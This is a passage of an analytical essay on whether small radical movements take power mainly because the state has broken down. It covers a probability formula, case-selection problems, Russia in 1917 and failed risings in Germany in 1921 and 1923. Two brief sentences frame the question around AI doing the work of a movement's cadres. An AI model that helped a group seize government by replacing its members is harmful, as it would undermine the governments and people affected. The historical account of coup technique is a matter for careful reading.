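# State breakdown and seizures of power by small radical movements

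## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A seizure of power means taking control of a country's central government by means outside that government's own rules. Most attempts fail because a government normally commands far more armed people than anyone who wants to replace it, but small radical movements have succeeded in a few cases. The Bolsheviks, a Marxist party whose membership was tiny compared with the Russian army, took the government of Russia in 1917. The Khmer Rouge, the Cambodian communists, captured Phnom Penh in 1975 from an army that was larger than theirs on paper. In Iran in 1979, the clerical followers of Ayatollah Khomeini took power even though the shah had built one of the strongest armies in the region. The Taliban, an Afghan Islamist movement, took Kabul in 1996 and again in August 2021, the second time from a government whose soldiers and police outnumbered them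 several times over on paper.

One explanation is that these movements won because the state had already broken down, so opportunity decided the outcome and organization mattered much less. Foran's *Taking Power* (2005) lists a similar idea among the findings of the comparative historians of the 1920s and 1930s, who held that revolutions break out more because of a crisis in the state than because of active opposition. If this explanation is right, a movement gains little from more or better members while the state still stands, and would gain equally little from AI that did those members' work. Otherwise, organization is worth worrying about even in countries whose governments look secure.

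### Terms

State breakdown is the loss of a government's ability to pay, command and rely on its armed forces and officials, whether or not anyone has yet replaced it. A hated government whose soldiers are paid and obey orders has not broken down, and neither has one whose ruler could use force but hesitates. The clearest sign is defection, when soldiers or police desert, refuse orders, surrender by agreement or change sides. Goldstone, in *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World*, uses "state breakdown" for the great crises of England, France, Turkey and China between 1600 and 1850, and traces them to population growth, divided elites and empty treasuries. The definition above covers only the symptoms and leaves the causes open.

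A seizure of power counts only if the new rulers hold the central government for at least a year. The Sicilian rising of 1848, which the historical sociologist Tilly (1973) recounts at length in *Does Modernization Breed Revolution?*, does not meet this definition. A few hundred insurgents in Palermo held off the troops of the Bourbon king, who ruled the island from Naples, and within about a month revolutionary committees governed almost all of Sicily. The committees lasted more than a year, until May 1849, but they never took control of the central government in Naples.

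A small movement has few committed members compared with both the population and the state's forces on paper. Both ratios matter, since a party can be tiny relative to a large country's population and still outnumber a weak army. The committed members are cadres, trained people who recruit, organize, fight and govern for the movement. People who vote for it, march with it or merely prefer it to the government are supporters, and a small movement can have millions of them. The distinction matters because *Revolutions*, Beck's review of the research, concludes that successful challenges come from broad coalitions that include part of the elite, and that the field has abandoned the Marxist picture of a vanguard making the revolution alone. A small movement may still end up governing after a broad coalition has won.

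Organizational capacity is what a movement can do at a given moment with its people, money, arms and discipline. It is close to what Tilly called mobilization, the gaining of collective control over resources such as labor, information, arms and money. Opportunity means conditions outside the movement's control that make a seizure possible, above all state breakdown. The loss of a patron, a foreign state whose money, weapons or troops keep a government going, can be another. Any organized group that tries to become the next government once the old one fails is a contender. (Tilly used that word more loosely, for any group that applies resources to influence a government.)

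Most of the relevant scholarship is about revolutions, and scholars disagree about what a revolution is. Beck, in *Revolutions Against the State*, counts about a dozen kinds that scholars have distinguished, including peasant, urban, nonviolent and negotiated revolutions. The most influential definition comes from the sociologist Theda Skocpol, who required a rapid transformation of both state and class structures, carried out partly by revolts from below. Tilly required much less. For him a revolution begins when rival blocs make effective and incompatible claims on one government, and ends when a single bloc regains control. Beck would also require the rivals to hold different visions of the social order, which excludes coups and ordinary civil wars.

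The choice of definition determines which cases a scholar studies. Foran adopts Skocpol's definition and so leaves out Khmer Rouge Cambodia, because it lacked mass participation. He keeps Grenada in 1979, where a small group also took power, because its much smaller society embraced the change at once. A definition that requires mass revolt excludes some of the takeovers that are hard to explain. The claim about breakdown concerns who gains control of the government, which a seizure of power settles whether or not the winners go on to remake society.

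### Necessary, sufficient or binding

"They won because the state had broken down" can mean at least three things, and arguments about revolution often slide from one to another.

The claim can mean that breakdown is necessary, so that no small movement takes power from a state that still works. This strict version fails if there is even one well-documented case in which a small movement took and held the central government while the state could still pay, command and rely on its forces. Refuting the softer version, that this almost never happens, would take several such cases. Both versions become true by definition if "broken down" just means "failed to stop the movement", because then no case could count against them. Tilly similarly listed the government's inability or unwillingness to suppress its challengers among the apparently necessary conditions of revolution, then admitted that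 his list added little to his definition of revolution.

The claim can mean that breakdown is sufficient, so that once the state fails, a small radical movement will take power. Every breakdown that ended otherwise is evidence against this. Generals, the old elite under a new name, a broad coalition or a foreign army may take over instead, and sometimes nobody governs the whole country for years.

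The claim can also mean that breakdown is the binding constraint, the factor whose shortage limits the result, so that more of the other factors adds little or nothing. A bakery whose single oven is always full sells no more bread after it hires a second baker. Once the owner buys another oven, the shortage may well be of bakers. The term comes from economics, and *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) used it to argue against handing poor countries long lists of reforms. The paper points out that a government may tax foreign borrowing very heavily and yet gain almost nothing by lifting the tax if the economy is held back because few firms want to invest. The most visible obstacle may not be the binding one. A movement's most visible weakness is usually that it has few members, and on this reading of the claim, having more members would not have helped.

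A condition can be necessary without being the binding constraint, the one in short supply. Fire needs oxygen, but a fire that will not light rarely lacks it. In a country where the state collapsed a decade ago and several militias compete for the capital, breakdown may still be necessary, but it is no longer scarce, and organization could decide which militia wins. The claim that breakdown is the binding constraint would be seriously weakened if well-organized movements beat working states clearly more often than badly organized ones did, or if organized movements could cause the breakdown. If the best-organized contender won after the state had failed, that would not refute the claim, though it would refute the broader statement that organization did not matter.

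### The formula

A short piece of probability keeps these claims apart. Over some period, say ten years, a state either breaks down or does not, and a movement has some chance of winning in each event. Its overall chance is therefore

P = b × w1 + (1 − b) × w0

P is the chance that the movement seizes power, and b is the chance that the state breaks down during the period. The movement's chance of seizing power is w1 if the state breaks down and w0 if it does not. Only one contender can hold the central government at a time, so the w1 values of rivals in the same country cannot add up to more than one.

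Strict necessity is the statement that w0 is zero. Strict sufficiency says that w1 is one or, if several small movements are competing, that their w1s together make one. The binding-constraint claim is about changes. Suppose a movement gains organizational capacity and everything else stays as it was. For small changes, its overall chance moves by approximately

change in P ≈ b × (change in w1) + (1 − b) × (change in w0) + (w1 − w0) × (change in b)

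The first term is the gain from being better prepared when breakdown comes. It is proportional to b, so where breakdown is unlikely even a large improvement in w1 adds little to P. The second term is the gain against a state that still works, and the third is the gain from making breakdown more likely. The binding-constraint claim requires all three to be small, so a single large term would refute it. The answer can differ by country, because in a state already close to failure b is high and most of any improvement in w1 carries through to P. Using AI in place of cadres could change P only through these same terms.

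### Which cases count

The famous cases are a poor sample because they became famous through the movement's victory. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, illustrated the problem with an example from economics. Scholars had noticed that five fast-growing countries, including South Korea and Brazil, all kept their labor unions weak, and concluded that weak unions help growth. Geddes scored developing countries in general on the same scale and found no such relationship. Labor repression accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in growth, and growth was slightly lower where repression was greater. Slow-growing countries repressed labor just as often as fast-growing ones.

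Geddes then tested Skocpol's argument, built mainly on France, Russia and China, that military defeat or threat from abroad helps to set off revolutions. She looked at Latin American countries with roughly the social structure that Skocpol's theory requires and identified military defeats that had led to invasion or loss of territory. Of eight such defeats, only Bolivia's in 1935 was followed by a revolution within twenty years, in 1952. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without such a defeat. Defeat was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for revolution. Geddes thought the result cast doubt on the theory, though she did not call it a definitive test.

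Sekhon, in *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004), read the same table differently. Revolution followed one defeat in eight. For comparison, he divided the history of countries that had not lost a war into twenty-year blocks and found a revolution in about one block in eighteen, or one in thirty-four on a wider count. In these data, defeat went with a higher chance of revolution, though it did not guarantee one. The evidence is thin because Bolivia is the table's only case of revolution after defeat, and Sekhon did not claim that the difference was statistically significant. His method is useful here because his two fractions have the same form as w1 and w0, with defeat in place of breakdown.

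Estimating w1 requires data on every breakdown, including those that generals or rival parties won. Estimating w0 requires data on risings against states that had not broken down, nearly all of which failed and most of which few people remember. The famous successes alone can test whether breakdown is necessary, since a single success against a working state would count against it, but they can't test whether it is sufficient. The estimate of w0 is lower if one counts every quiet decade than if one counts only the decades in which some movement tried to seize power, as the gap between one in eighteen and one in thirty-four shows.

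### When the movement causes the breakdown

If the movement helped to break the state, the formula's b cannot be read as luck and w1 as skill. Tilly observed that a rise in a challenger's armed strength, whether through theft, purchase, training or outside help, is equivalent to a fall in the government's own. A movement that ambushes pay convoys, murders district officials and talks garrisons into surrender will leave the government unable to pay, command or rely on its forces. An observer who sees only the end, when a small movement walks into the capital of a broken state, may well conclude that the movement was lucky.

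The opposite mistake is just as possible. A lost war can wreck an army and also, as Tilly noted, send men with military training home to most of the groups competing for power. The breakdown and the movement's growth would then have a common cause, and neither would have produced the other. Sekhon raised a similar worry about Skocpol's theory, that weak states may be more likely both to be attacked and to undergo revolution. Beck reports that later research found little correlation between war and revolution, and that some scholars now think the uncertainty a revolution creates leads to war.

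Part of the remedy is to look for breakdown before the outcome is known. Tilly criticized the political scientist Samuel Huntington for using the revolutions that followed to judge how far regimes had fallen behind the demands on them, without showing how anyone could have distinguished those regimes beforehand from the many monarchies and dictatorships that survived. The fall of the capital is therefore not itself evidence that the state had broken down, but missed wages, mass desertion and refused orders can be if they date from before the movement's main offensive. Even then, years of earlier guerrilla war could have caused these problems, so it helps to know whether units that had never faced the movement were also falling apart.

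## Russia, February to October 1917

Russia had two revolutions in 1917. In February, strikes and a soldiers' mutiny in Petrograd, then the capital, brought down Tsar Nicholas II. Politicians from the Duma, a parliament with few powers, formed a Provisional Government to run the country until voters could elect a Constituent Assembly. In October the Bolsheviks, led by Vladimir Lenin, overthrew the Provisional Government. (All dates follow the Russian calendar of the time, which ran thirteen days behind the Western one.)

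Russia is the best-known case supporting the breakdown explanation, because the monarchy fell eight months before the Bolsheviks took over. According to a much-repeated phrase, they found power lying in the streets and picked it up. Nobody knows who said it first. People credit Lenin or his colleague Leon Trotsky, but Read (2014) points out in *Revolutions (Russian Empire)* that the sources for these attributions cite only each other. The phrase does not explain why the Bolsheviks picked power up and their rivals did not.

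### The army and the fall of the tsar

By the end of 1916 the tsar's army had replaced most of its men twice. Astashov, in *Between Acceptance and Refusal*, a study of soldiers' attitudes, counts 4.5 million regulars and reservists in the first wave, which had almost ceased to exist by the autumn of 1915. A second wave of about 6.4 million men, mostly from the home guard, had suffered heavy losses by the autumn of 1916. The third wave was 4.2 million men, largely young conscripts with even less training. By the general staff's figures, more than 3.6 million soldiers surrendered or went missing during the war, almost a quarter of everyone drafted. About four fifths of these losses came in 1915 and 1916, before the February Revolution.

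Desertion also began early. The authorities had caught 195,130 men leaving the war zone for the interior before 1 March 1917, and 365,137 by 1 August. That is roughly 6,300 a month before the revolution and 34,000 a month after it. Both rates understate desertion because they exclude men who were not caught.

Food shortages and rising prices linked the front to the cities. According to Astashov, peasant soldiers accepted service on the unspoken condition that the state would look after their families. As prices rose and goods ran short, they increasingly named merchants, profiteers and landowners as the enemy in their letters home. Wildman's *The End of the Russian Imperial Army* (1980), the first detailed study of the collapse, also treats the upheavals in the army and in society together.

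The revolution began in Petrograd on 23 February, when female textile workers protesting against bread shortages joined a march for women's rights. Two days later the city was in effect on general strike. From 26 February soldiers of the garrison refused orders to march against the crowds and joined them, bringing their weapons. In the revolution of 1905 the garrison had stayed loyal, and the tsar had survived more than a year of revolt by almost the whole of society. In 1917 unrest in Petrograd alone brought him down in about a week.

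Alexander Rabinowitch, a historian of the Petrograd Bolsheviks, explains part of the difference in *The Petrograd Garrison and the Bolshevik Seizure of Power*. The Guards regiments that had protected the monarchy in 1905 had been lost in the fighting of 1914 to 1916. The 215,000 to 300,000 men who replaced them were mostly raw wartime recruits, and many others had already served at the front and did not want to go back. According to Read, six of the seven front commanders, acting in concert with Duma leaders, telegraphed the tsar asking him to abdicate because they hoped a new government would fight the war better. Nicholas abdicated on 2 March, having lost the support of both the soldiers in his capital and the commanders of his armies.

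The Bolshevik leadership contributed very little to the February Revolution. Lenin was in exile abroad, and the revolutionaries in Petrograd did not expect the unrest to succeed. Skocpol's account of Russia also centers on the collapse of an army worn down by war.

### Two authorities in the capital

Two bodies replaced the tsar's ministers. The Provisional Government had formal authority, while the Petrograd Soviet, a council of delegates from factories and regiments, had the loyalty of the garrison. *Dual Power* (Peeling, 2014) lists the Soviet's conditions for supporting the government, which included abolishing the police and promising not to disarm the units that had joined the revolution or send them to the front. The government therefore depended on the army for public order in Petrograd just as it gave up the right to move the troops stationed there.

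On 1 March, in Order No. 1, the Soviet told soldiers to elect a committee in every unit, gave the committees control of the weapons, and told troops to obey the new government's military orders only if these did not conflict with the Soviet's. Two parties other than the Bolsheviks controlled the Soviet's executive committee: the Mensheviks, Marxists who thought Russia needed a long period of capitalism before socialism, and the Socialist Revolutionaries, who had the largest peasant following.

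The effect was visible by April, when several regiments joined street protests against the government's war aims. General Lavr Kornilov, who commanded the Petrograd district, ordered them back to barracks. They ignored him but stopped when the Soviet's executive committee asked them to. A government that can command the soldiers in its capital only through another body has already broken down in the way that matters for a seizure of power, whatever its legal standing.

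Siegelbaum's *Revolution in the Army* puts desertions in the first weeks after February at 100,000 to 150,000, out of an army of about 7.5 million. On 16 April the commander in chief, General Alekseev, reported that "the army is systematically falling apart". For the provinces, Peeling cites local studies of towns such as Kazan, where the soviet and the government's officials worked together well enough, but also the historian Orlando Figes, who thinks that all central power was breaking down by then.

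Alekseev blamed "defeatist literature and propaganda", and the Bolsheviks did produce some. But in March they were short of trained agitators, and in early April soldiers were angry with them because Lenin had travelled home through Germany with the enemy's permission. *Soldatskaia pravda*, the party's newspaper for soldiers, first appeared only on 15 April. Its print run soon reached 50,000 copies a day, half of them for the front, and it attacked every attempt to restore discipline. Most plausibly, the party made it harder for the state to recover from a breakdown that had other causes. In the formula's terms, the Bolsheviks' effect on b was small in February and larger by the summer.

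### From the June offensive to Kornilov

Alexander Kerensky, a socialist lawyer who became war minister in May and prime minister in July, tried to rebuild the army by launching an offensive, and toured the fronts to raise enthusiasm for it. Many units debated whether to take part. Denikin (1917), in *Anton Denikin on Mutiny in the Russian Army*, complained that the committee of the Second Army voted against attacking on 1 June and reversed itself on 10 June, while the soviet at Minsk refused to authorize the attack by 123 votes to 79. Denikin, a general, detested the committees, so his choice of examples is hardly neutral, but the votes are specific enough to be credible. The offensive began on 18 June and made some early gains but then collapsed, and the army disintegrated faster than before.

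The offensive also required fresh troops, which meant taking men from Petrograd. When the First Machine Gun Regiment, where Bolshevik influence was strong, was ordered to send men and arms to the front, it began an armed rising on 3 July. Kronstadt sailors and factory workers joined it. For about two days the government was at the mercy of the crowd, with almost no garrison troops willing to defend it. Lenin had thought it was too early, and the party's Central Committee took the lead only late and reluctantly.

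The rising failed even though the Bolsheviks already had tens of thousands of members in the city, and the reasons are the most useful evidence in the Russian case about degrees of breakdown. Several Guards regiments that had been among the first to mutiny in February stayed in their barracks. Regiments that had been neutral came to the government's aid after news arrived that loyal troops were on their way from the front and the government released documents purporting to show that Lenin was a German agent. So in early July the state could not rely on the garrison in the capital but could still find reliable soldiers elsewhere.

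Kerensky approved a plan to break up the rebellious regiments and remove 100,000 men from the garrison. The government arrested many Bolshevik organizers among the soldiers and closed the party's newspapers, and Lenin fled to Finland. The repression soon weakened. Field commanders did not want mutinous soldiers as replacements, the government never brought the arrested Bolsheviks to trial, and the party's newspaper for soldiers returned under a new name.

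In late August the right made its own attempt to take power. Kornilov, by then commander in chief, moved troops towards Petrograd, ostensibly to suppress the Soviet. Kerensky came to believe that Kornilov meant to overthrow him too, and turned to the Soviet for help. The Soviet's supporters got weapons, the government released imprisoned Bolsheviks, and delegates talked Kornilov's soldiers out of advancing.

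Kerensky lost the support of both sides because of the Kornilov affair. Conservative officers thought he had betrayed Kornilov, while soldiers knew he had been negotiating with Kornilov about restoring the death penalty and curbing the committees. Rabinowitch concludes that the affair destroyed what remained of the garrison's loyalty to the government and of the officers' moral authority over the garrison. Kornilov's defeat removed the most organized contender on the right, and the government now had nobody to call on if the left rose again.

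### The October takeover

Early in October, with German forces advancing in the Baltic, Kerensky ordered much of the garrison to prepare for the front. The soldiers took this for a second Kornilov plot. Nearly all the major regiments that had refused to follow the Bolsheviks in July now declared for the Soviet, and the Cossack units the government trusted most either did the same or announced that they were neutral.

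The Bolsheviks, who had won a majority in the Petrograd Soviet at the end of August, used the Soviet's authority to turn this mood into control of the garrison. A Menshevik had proposed a committee to examine the city's defense. Under Bolshevik supervision it became the Military Revolutionary Committee, with about 66 members and a chairman from the left wing of the Socialist Revolutionaries. On 20 October the committee began replacing the government's commissars in regiments and arms depots with its own. The next day it demanded the right to countersign all orders to the troops. When the district commander refused, the committee got almost the whole garrison to agree that orders without its signature were invalid. By 23 October it controlled the garrison and the distribution of weapons. Trotsky later judged that this had settled the outcome "three-fourths, if not nine-tenths".

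On 24 October Kerensky closed two Bolshevik newspapers and sent troops to hold key points in the city. The committee's forces took those points back, usually by persuasion, and over the next day occupied the telephone exchange, the post office, the state bank, the railway stations and the main bridges. On the evening of 25 October they entered the Winter Palace and arrested the ministers.

Nobody made a reliable count of the people who acted for the committee on those two days. The usual estimates run to a few tens of thousands of soldiers, sailors and Red Guards (armed factory workers), in a city whose garrison had shrunk to perhaps 150,000. The Italian writer Curzio Malaparte later claimed that a far smaller squad of specialists carried out the seizure, which Trotsky denied. By any of these figures, most of the garrison took no part. When serious fighting came later, the sailors and Red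 Guards proved more reliable than the garrison soldiers. In October the garrison helped the committee by not defending the government. Rabinowitch thinks that a few well-armed and disciplined units on the government's side might have stopped the Bolsheviks, but that by October there were almost none.

### How small the party was

The Bolshevik party was tiny when the tsar fell. Its membership in February 1917 is usually given as about 24,000, but this is a later estimate, since the party was illegal and could not keep proper rolls. The reports from April onward by Yakov Sverdlov, who ran the party's organization, are inconsistent with each other.

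Sverdlov told the party's Sixth Congress, which opened in late July, that the April conference had represented 80,000 members. One translation of his report gives 200,000 members for the congress itself, while the official Soviet *The History of the Civil War in the U.S.S.R.* gives his figure as 240,000. *Condition of the Bolshevik Party* (Sverdlov, 1918), from the following March, puts the membership represented at the congress at about 180,000. Some of the gap may come from organizations that sent no delegates. The first twelve regions in the official history's list add up to 211,000, so 180,000 is probably too low for the whole party.

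There is no good count of Bolshevik party members for October. Soviet histories often give 350,000, but Sverdlov claimed only "at least 300,000" in March 1918, after what he called enormous growth. The table compares these figures with a population of about 160 million and an army of 7.5 million, without adjusting for the army's shrinkage during the year.

| 1917 | Members | People per member | Soldiers per member |
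|---|---|---|---|
| February | about 24,000 | 6,700 | 310 |
| April | 80,000 | 2,000 | 94 |
| August | 180,000 to 240,000 | 670 to 890 | 31 to 42 |
| October | perhaps 200,000 to 350,000 | 460 to 800 | 21 to 38 |

The Bolsheviks were a small movement all year by both ratios, but their membership grew about tenfold, almost entirely after the monarchy fell. Most of the cadres who took power in October had joined when the party was legal, the political police were gone, and the collapse was already under way. A movement's chance of winning after a breakdown (w1 in the formula) therefore depends partly on how fast it can recruit once the state has failed, and its size beforehand may be a poor guide to that speed.

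The national ratios also don't show how concentrated the party was. According to Read, people across 90 percent of the country hardly knew the Bolsheviks as late as the Kornilov affair. The party was strongest in the big cities and in the military units of the northwest. Petrograd had about 41,000 party members in August, roughly one for every four soldiers in the autumn garrison. The movement was therefore not especially small in the one city where the government could fall in a day.

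In the election to the Constituent Assembly, held in November after the takeover, the Bolsheviks won about a quarter of the vote and the Socialist Revolutionaries around two fifths. The Bolsheviks clearly lost, but they received nearly ten million votes, about thirty or more for each party member. Their share of the vote was far above their national average in Petrograd, in Moscow and among soldiers on the fronts nearest those cities. The Assembly met for a single day in January 1918 before the Bolsheviks closed it.

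### Why the Bolsheviks and not their rivals

The American historian Crane Brinton compared the English, American, French and Russian revolutions in *The Anatomy of Revolution* (1938) and found a common sequence. The old regime falls, moderates take over, radicals push the moderates out, and a calmer period follows, which he called Thermidor after the month in which the French radical leader Robespierre fell. The moderates inherit the old regime's debts and unfinished wars, and the radicals can blame them for both. Russia from February to October fits this sequence closely. America fits it less well, since the moderates there largely kept control. But Brinton started from four famous revolutions, so his comparison leaves out many breakdowns in which moderates or generals held on. The sequence also doesn't predict which radicals will win, and in Petrograd anarchists and dissident Socialist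 Revolutionaries, as well as the Bolsheviks, attacked the government from the left.

The war and land explain much of the Bolsheviks' rise. The Mensheviks and Socialist Revolutionaries joined coalition cabinets in May, July and September, and so shared the blame for continuing the war and failing to deliver land reform. Lenin had insisted in April that the Bolsheviks give the government no support, so they were the only large party that soldiers could not blame for the June offensive. The Bolsheviks were opportunistic about land. Their policy was to nationalize it, but they supported peasant land seizures when the first big wave began in September.

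The Bolsheviks had to work harder to gain a hold on the soldiers. All the major parties eventually set up military branches, but according to Rabinowitch only the Bolshevik one was really active in the garrison. It formed party cells in battalions and companies, ran a soldiers' club in the basement of the party's headquarters, and printed letters from the front in its newspaper. Trotsky's *The History of the Russian Revolution* describes the soldiers' committees before the June offensive as turning into assistants of the officers, and the Bolsheviks recruited among soldiers who saw them the same way. Moderates still controlled most regimental committees until the Kornilov affair, after which several passed to the Bolsheviks within weeks.

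The Military Organization, the Bolshevik branch for soldiers, had only around 1,000 members in Petrograd in the summer, fewer than one for every hundred men in the garrison. Numbers evidently did not decide the contest among the parties, since the Socialist Revolutionaries had a wider following and still lost. History Hit's *Who Were the Bolsheviks and How Did They Rise to Power?* credits them with a million members that summer. That figure is doubtful, but the election leaves little doubt that they had more support.

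The Bolsheviks' rivals were also unwilling to take power when they could have had it. During the July rising, armed crowds demanded that the Soviet's leaders form a government, but the leaders refused. Mensheviks believed that socialists should not rule before capitalism had matured. Peeling adds that the leaders feared civil war, and that some historians think they doubted whether the soldiers who cheered them would obey them in office.

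On 12 and 14 September Lenin wrote from Finland demanding an immediate insurrection. The Central Committee voted to keep one copy of each letter and to make sure that nobody went into the streets. On 10 October, with Lenin present, it put an armed uprising on the agenda, though Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev voted against it. Five days later nineteen district representatives described the mood among Petrograd's workers and soldiers. Eight thought the masses were ready to fight, six could not tell, and five said there was no wish to come out at all. One organizer reported that people in his district would act if the Soviet asked them to, but few would act for the party.

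This last report explains why the takeover went through the Soviet and looked like self-defense. It also suggests that the party gained as much from the colleagues who resisted Lenin as from Lenin. An open rising in mid-September, before the dispute over the garrison's transfer, might well have failed like the one in July, and Stalin claimed that Lenin later admitted this.

Lenin's own theory of revolution included both opportunity and organization. In *The Collapse of the Second International* (1915), he held that popular refusal to go on as before is usually not enough for a revolution, and that "the upper classes should be unable" to go on as before either. He repeated in *"Left-Wing" Communism* (1920) that revolution can triumph only when the upper classes "cannot carry on in the old way". He counted Germany in the 1860s and Russia in 1879–80 as revolutionary situations that did not lead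 to revolution, because a government never falls, even in a crisis, unless someone topples it. His idea of a revolutionary situation is broader than state breakdown, since it also includes worsening poverty and growing activity among the masses. He thought Russia was in one in 1905, when the Petrograd garrison was still obeying orders.

### Conspiracy or popular support

Historians disagree about what kind of organization won. Rabinowitch summarizes the older positions in *How the Bolsheviks Won* (2017). Soviet historians described a popular rising led by a disciplined party and a brilliant leader. Most Western historians described a well-executed military coup without much popular support, carried out by a small, united, conspiratorial organization that was controlled by Lenin and partly funded by Germany. The best-known modern version of the Western view is Richard Pipes's *The Russian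 Revolution* (1990), which describes October as a coup d'état.

Much of the evidence fits Pipes's account. Few people fought, and most soldiers stayed in barracks. The men who brought the government down acted hours before a national Congress of Soviets was due to open, so the congress met with the matter already decided. The soldiers had wanted a government of all the socialist parties in the soviets, but they soon got one-party rule. The American historian Robert Daniels argued that the armed action of 24 and 25 October mattered because it caused a final break with the moderate socialists, without which Lenin could not have set up an all-Bolshevik dictatorship.

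The conspiracy account explains the party itself less well. Lenin had argued since 1902 for a tight organization of professional revolutionaries, but the Bolsheviks of 1917 ignored his letters and quarrelled over the uprising. One of their leaders, Kamenev, effectively revealed the plan in a newspaper a week beforehand. Rabinowitch expected to find that the party had tightened its discipline after the July defeat, but found that it had not. *The Bolsheviks Come to Power* attributes the party's success largely to a program of peace, land and bread that people wanted and other parties would not offer. Rabinowitch writes that Bolshevik goals "as the masses understood them" had strong popular support. That qualification partly supports Pipes, since the masses understood soviet power to mean several parties governing together.

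In a passage that Resolute Reader (2025) quotes, Rabinowitch also credits the party's special effort to win over troops in the rear. On either view, organization was part of the reason the Bolsheviks succeeded. For Pipes, it consisted of a few determined people who knew what to occupy. Rabinowitch's evidence points to a looser organization, with people in the barracks who could tell the party's leaders what soldiers would or would not do. Neither account describes the Bolsheviks defeating an army that obeyed its government.

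The Bolsheviks met the one-year test for a seizure of power, but had to fight a civil war to do so. *The Bolsheviks Survive* (Rabinowitch, 2026) traces their survival in Petrograd to the methods that government and party bodies used to fight their enemies, contain labor unrest and keep the city supplied with food and fuel. The Provisional Government had failed at most of these tasks within eight months.

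## Risings against states that had not broken down, 1921–1967

In October 1917 the Bolsheviks took power from a government whose soldiers no longer obeyed it. Revolutionaries elsewhere soon tried to do the same against governments that still controlled their soldiers, and almost all of them failed. Those failures are the evidence on w0, a movement's chance of winning against a state that still works. Many leaders of these attempts knew that the state was intact but believed that trained squads in the capital, or a guerrilla band in the mountains, could overthrow it anyway.

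### Whether technique can replace opportunity

Curzio Malaparte, an Italian journalist and former Fascist, made the boldest case for trained squads in a 1931 book on the technique of the coup d'état. *The Bolshevik Coup d'Etat and Trotsky's Tactics of Insurrection, 1917*, an extract that a blog republished in 2010, treats the October Revolution as a technical problem. In his account, Kerensky posted 20,000 reliable men around the palaces, the ministries and army headquarters, and Trotsky at first left those buildings alone. For ten days about a thousand picked workers, soldiers and sailors wandered unarmed, in groups of three or four, through the telephone exchange, the power stations and the railway stations, memorizing the layouts. The squads for one station had 25 soldiers, two sailors and ten railwaymen. On 24 October they took the technical services, which left the ministers in a palace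 from which they could not govern. Malaparte concluded that any government that relied on police methods would have fallen in the same way.

This account is unreliable as history, and Trotsky said the dialogue was invented. It also undermines its own thesis. Malaparte's Trotsky says the city's disorganization serves him better than a general strike would, and the streets are full of deserters. When Lenin complains that the attack on the Winter Palace came late, Trotsky answers that he first had to be sure the garrison would not rescue the government. A thousand men could hold the telephone exchange because nobody sent a regiment to retake it.

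The real Trotsky replied in November 1932, in a speech to Danish students published as *In Defence Of October*. He quoted Malaparte's claim that the coup would have worked just as well against Raymond Poincaré, a French prime minister of the 1920s, and asked why successful revolutions were so rare "if only a few technical recipes suffice for their success". He said a revolutionary party could claim only the role of an obstetrician who has to perform a Caesarean.

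His *History* makes the logical point more carefully, against Auguste Blanqui, a nineteenth-century French conspirator who drew up rules for street fighting. Blanqui saw that bad tactics lose insurrections and inferred that good tactics would win them. Trotsky agreed with the observation but not the inference. In the formula's terms, better tactics can raise w1 but raise w0 very little. He accepted that few people fought in October, and thought that only about a thousand soldiers in the garrison were ready to fight for the Bolsheviks, scattered through a sympathetic but passive mass. In his view, October was unique because the party had won over the garrison before the fighting began.

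Trotsky's account still counts against the view that radical movements are limited mainly by a lack of opportunity. He listed the Paris Commune, the German and Austrian revolutions of 1918, Hungary, Bavaria, Italy in 1919, Germany in 1923, China and Spain, and concluded that the "weakest link" in all of them had been the party. If he was right, crises are common and good organizations are scarce. Germany and Austria in 1918 support him, since their armies had dissolved and moderate socialists, not revolutionaries, inherited power. But he used his own theory to judge whether a crisis was ripe, and several of his cases look different if judged by whether the soldiers still obeyed.

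Malaparte similarly writes in his chapter *Wolfgang Kapp* that Europe was ripe for revolution in 1919 and 1920 and that the rebels lacked only technique. His main example is the right-wing putsch of March 1920, when troops under General Walther von Lüttwitz occupied Berlin and made Kapp, a senior official, chancellor. The elected government fled and called a general strike. Trains, electricity and telephones stopped, many civil servants refused to work for Kapp, and he resigned on 17 March, after less than a week. Malaparte blames the rebels for not seizing the power plants and railway stations. Yet he also reports that Kapp sent in his own engineers, who could not get the services running again, which suggests that occupying the plants would not have been enough without their staff.

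The Kapp case also complicates the definition of breakdown. Senior army commanders had refused to fight the rebels, so for several days the elected government could not rely on its army. The loyalty of its officials and of millions of workers was enough for the government to survive.

### Communist risings in Germany, Estonia and China

In 1928, several officials of the Communist International (Comintern), the Moscow-based organization of the world's communist parties, published a manual on insurrection under the pseudonym A. Neuberg. *Armed Insurrection* attributes most defeats to bad timing. That explanation was convenient for the Comintern, which had encouraged some of the risings, but the manual's account of what went wrong is frank.

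One of its examples comes close to an experiment. On 14 August 1870 Blanqui's followers rose in Paris, and the population did not join them. Prussia then defeated the French army at Sedan, and on 4 September all Paris rose and the Second Empire fell. The conspirators were no more skillful than they had been three weeks earlier. They gained little from the breakdown, because republican politicians formed the new government.

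**Germany, March 1921.** The German Communist Party had about 350,000 members after a merger the previous winter, while the Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men, so by that measure the movement was not small. The rising began after the authorities sent police into the mining and industrial districts of central Germany, where workers were unusually radical. The party called a national general strike and hoped it would become an insurrection. Some of its thinkers justified this with a "theory of the offensive", according to which the age of revolution had begun and attack was always the right tactic.

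In central Germany several thousand workers took up arms, and strikers occupied the huge Leuna chemical works. Estimates of the number on strike run to a few hundred thousand, in a country of about 62 million. Neuberg says the party had misread the mood of workers elsewhere, who had suffered heavy defeats since the previous March and did not follow. The police did most of the fighting, with some army support, and retook Leuna on 29 March. No significant unit changed sides. The party called off the strike within days, after roughly 180 deaths, and lost perhaps half its members over the following months.

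**Hamburg, October 1923.** Germany looked far weaker by then. French and Belgian troops had occupied the Ruhr, its industrial heartland, and hyperinflation had made the currency worthless. The Comintern planned a national rising that would start from Saxony, where communists had just joined the state government, but the army marched into Saxony before it could begin. On 21 October a workers' conference in Chemnitz declined to call a general strike, so the party's leaders cancelled the rising.

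Hamburg's communists went ahead anyway, and historians disagree about whether the cancellation reached them late or local leaders ignored it. Before dawn on 23 October about 300 men attacked police stations across the city to get weapons, and captured many of the stations. They then built barricades in working-class districts such as Barmbek. Port workers were on strike, but most did not join the fighting. The police stayed loyal and cleared the barricades over the next two days. About a hundred people died, most of them bystanders.

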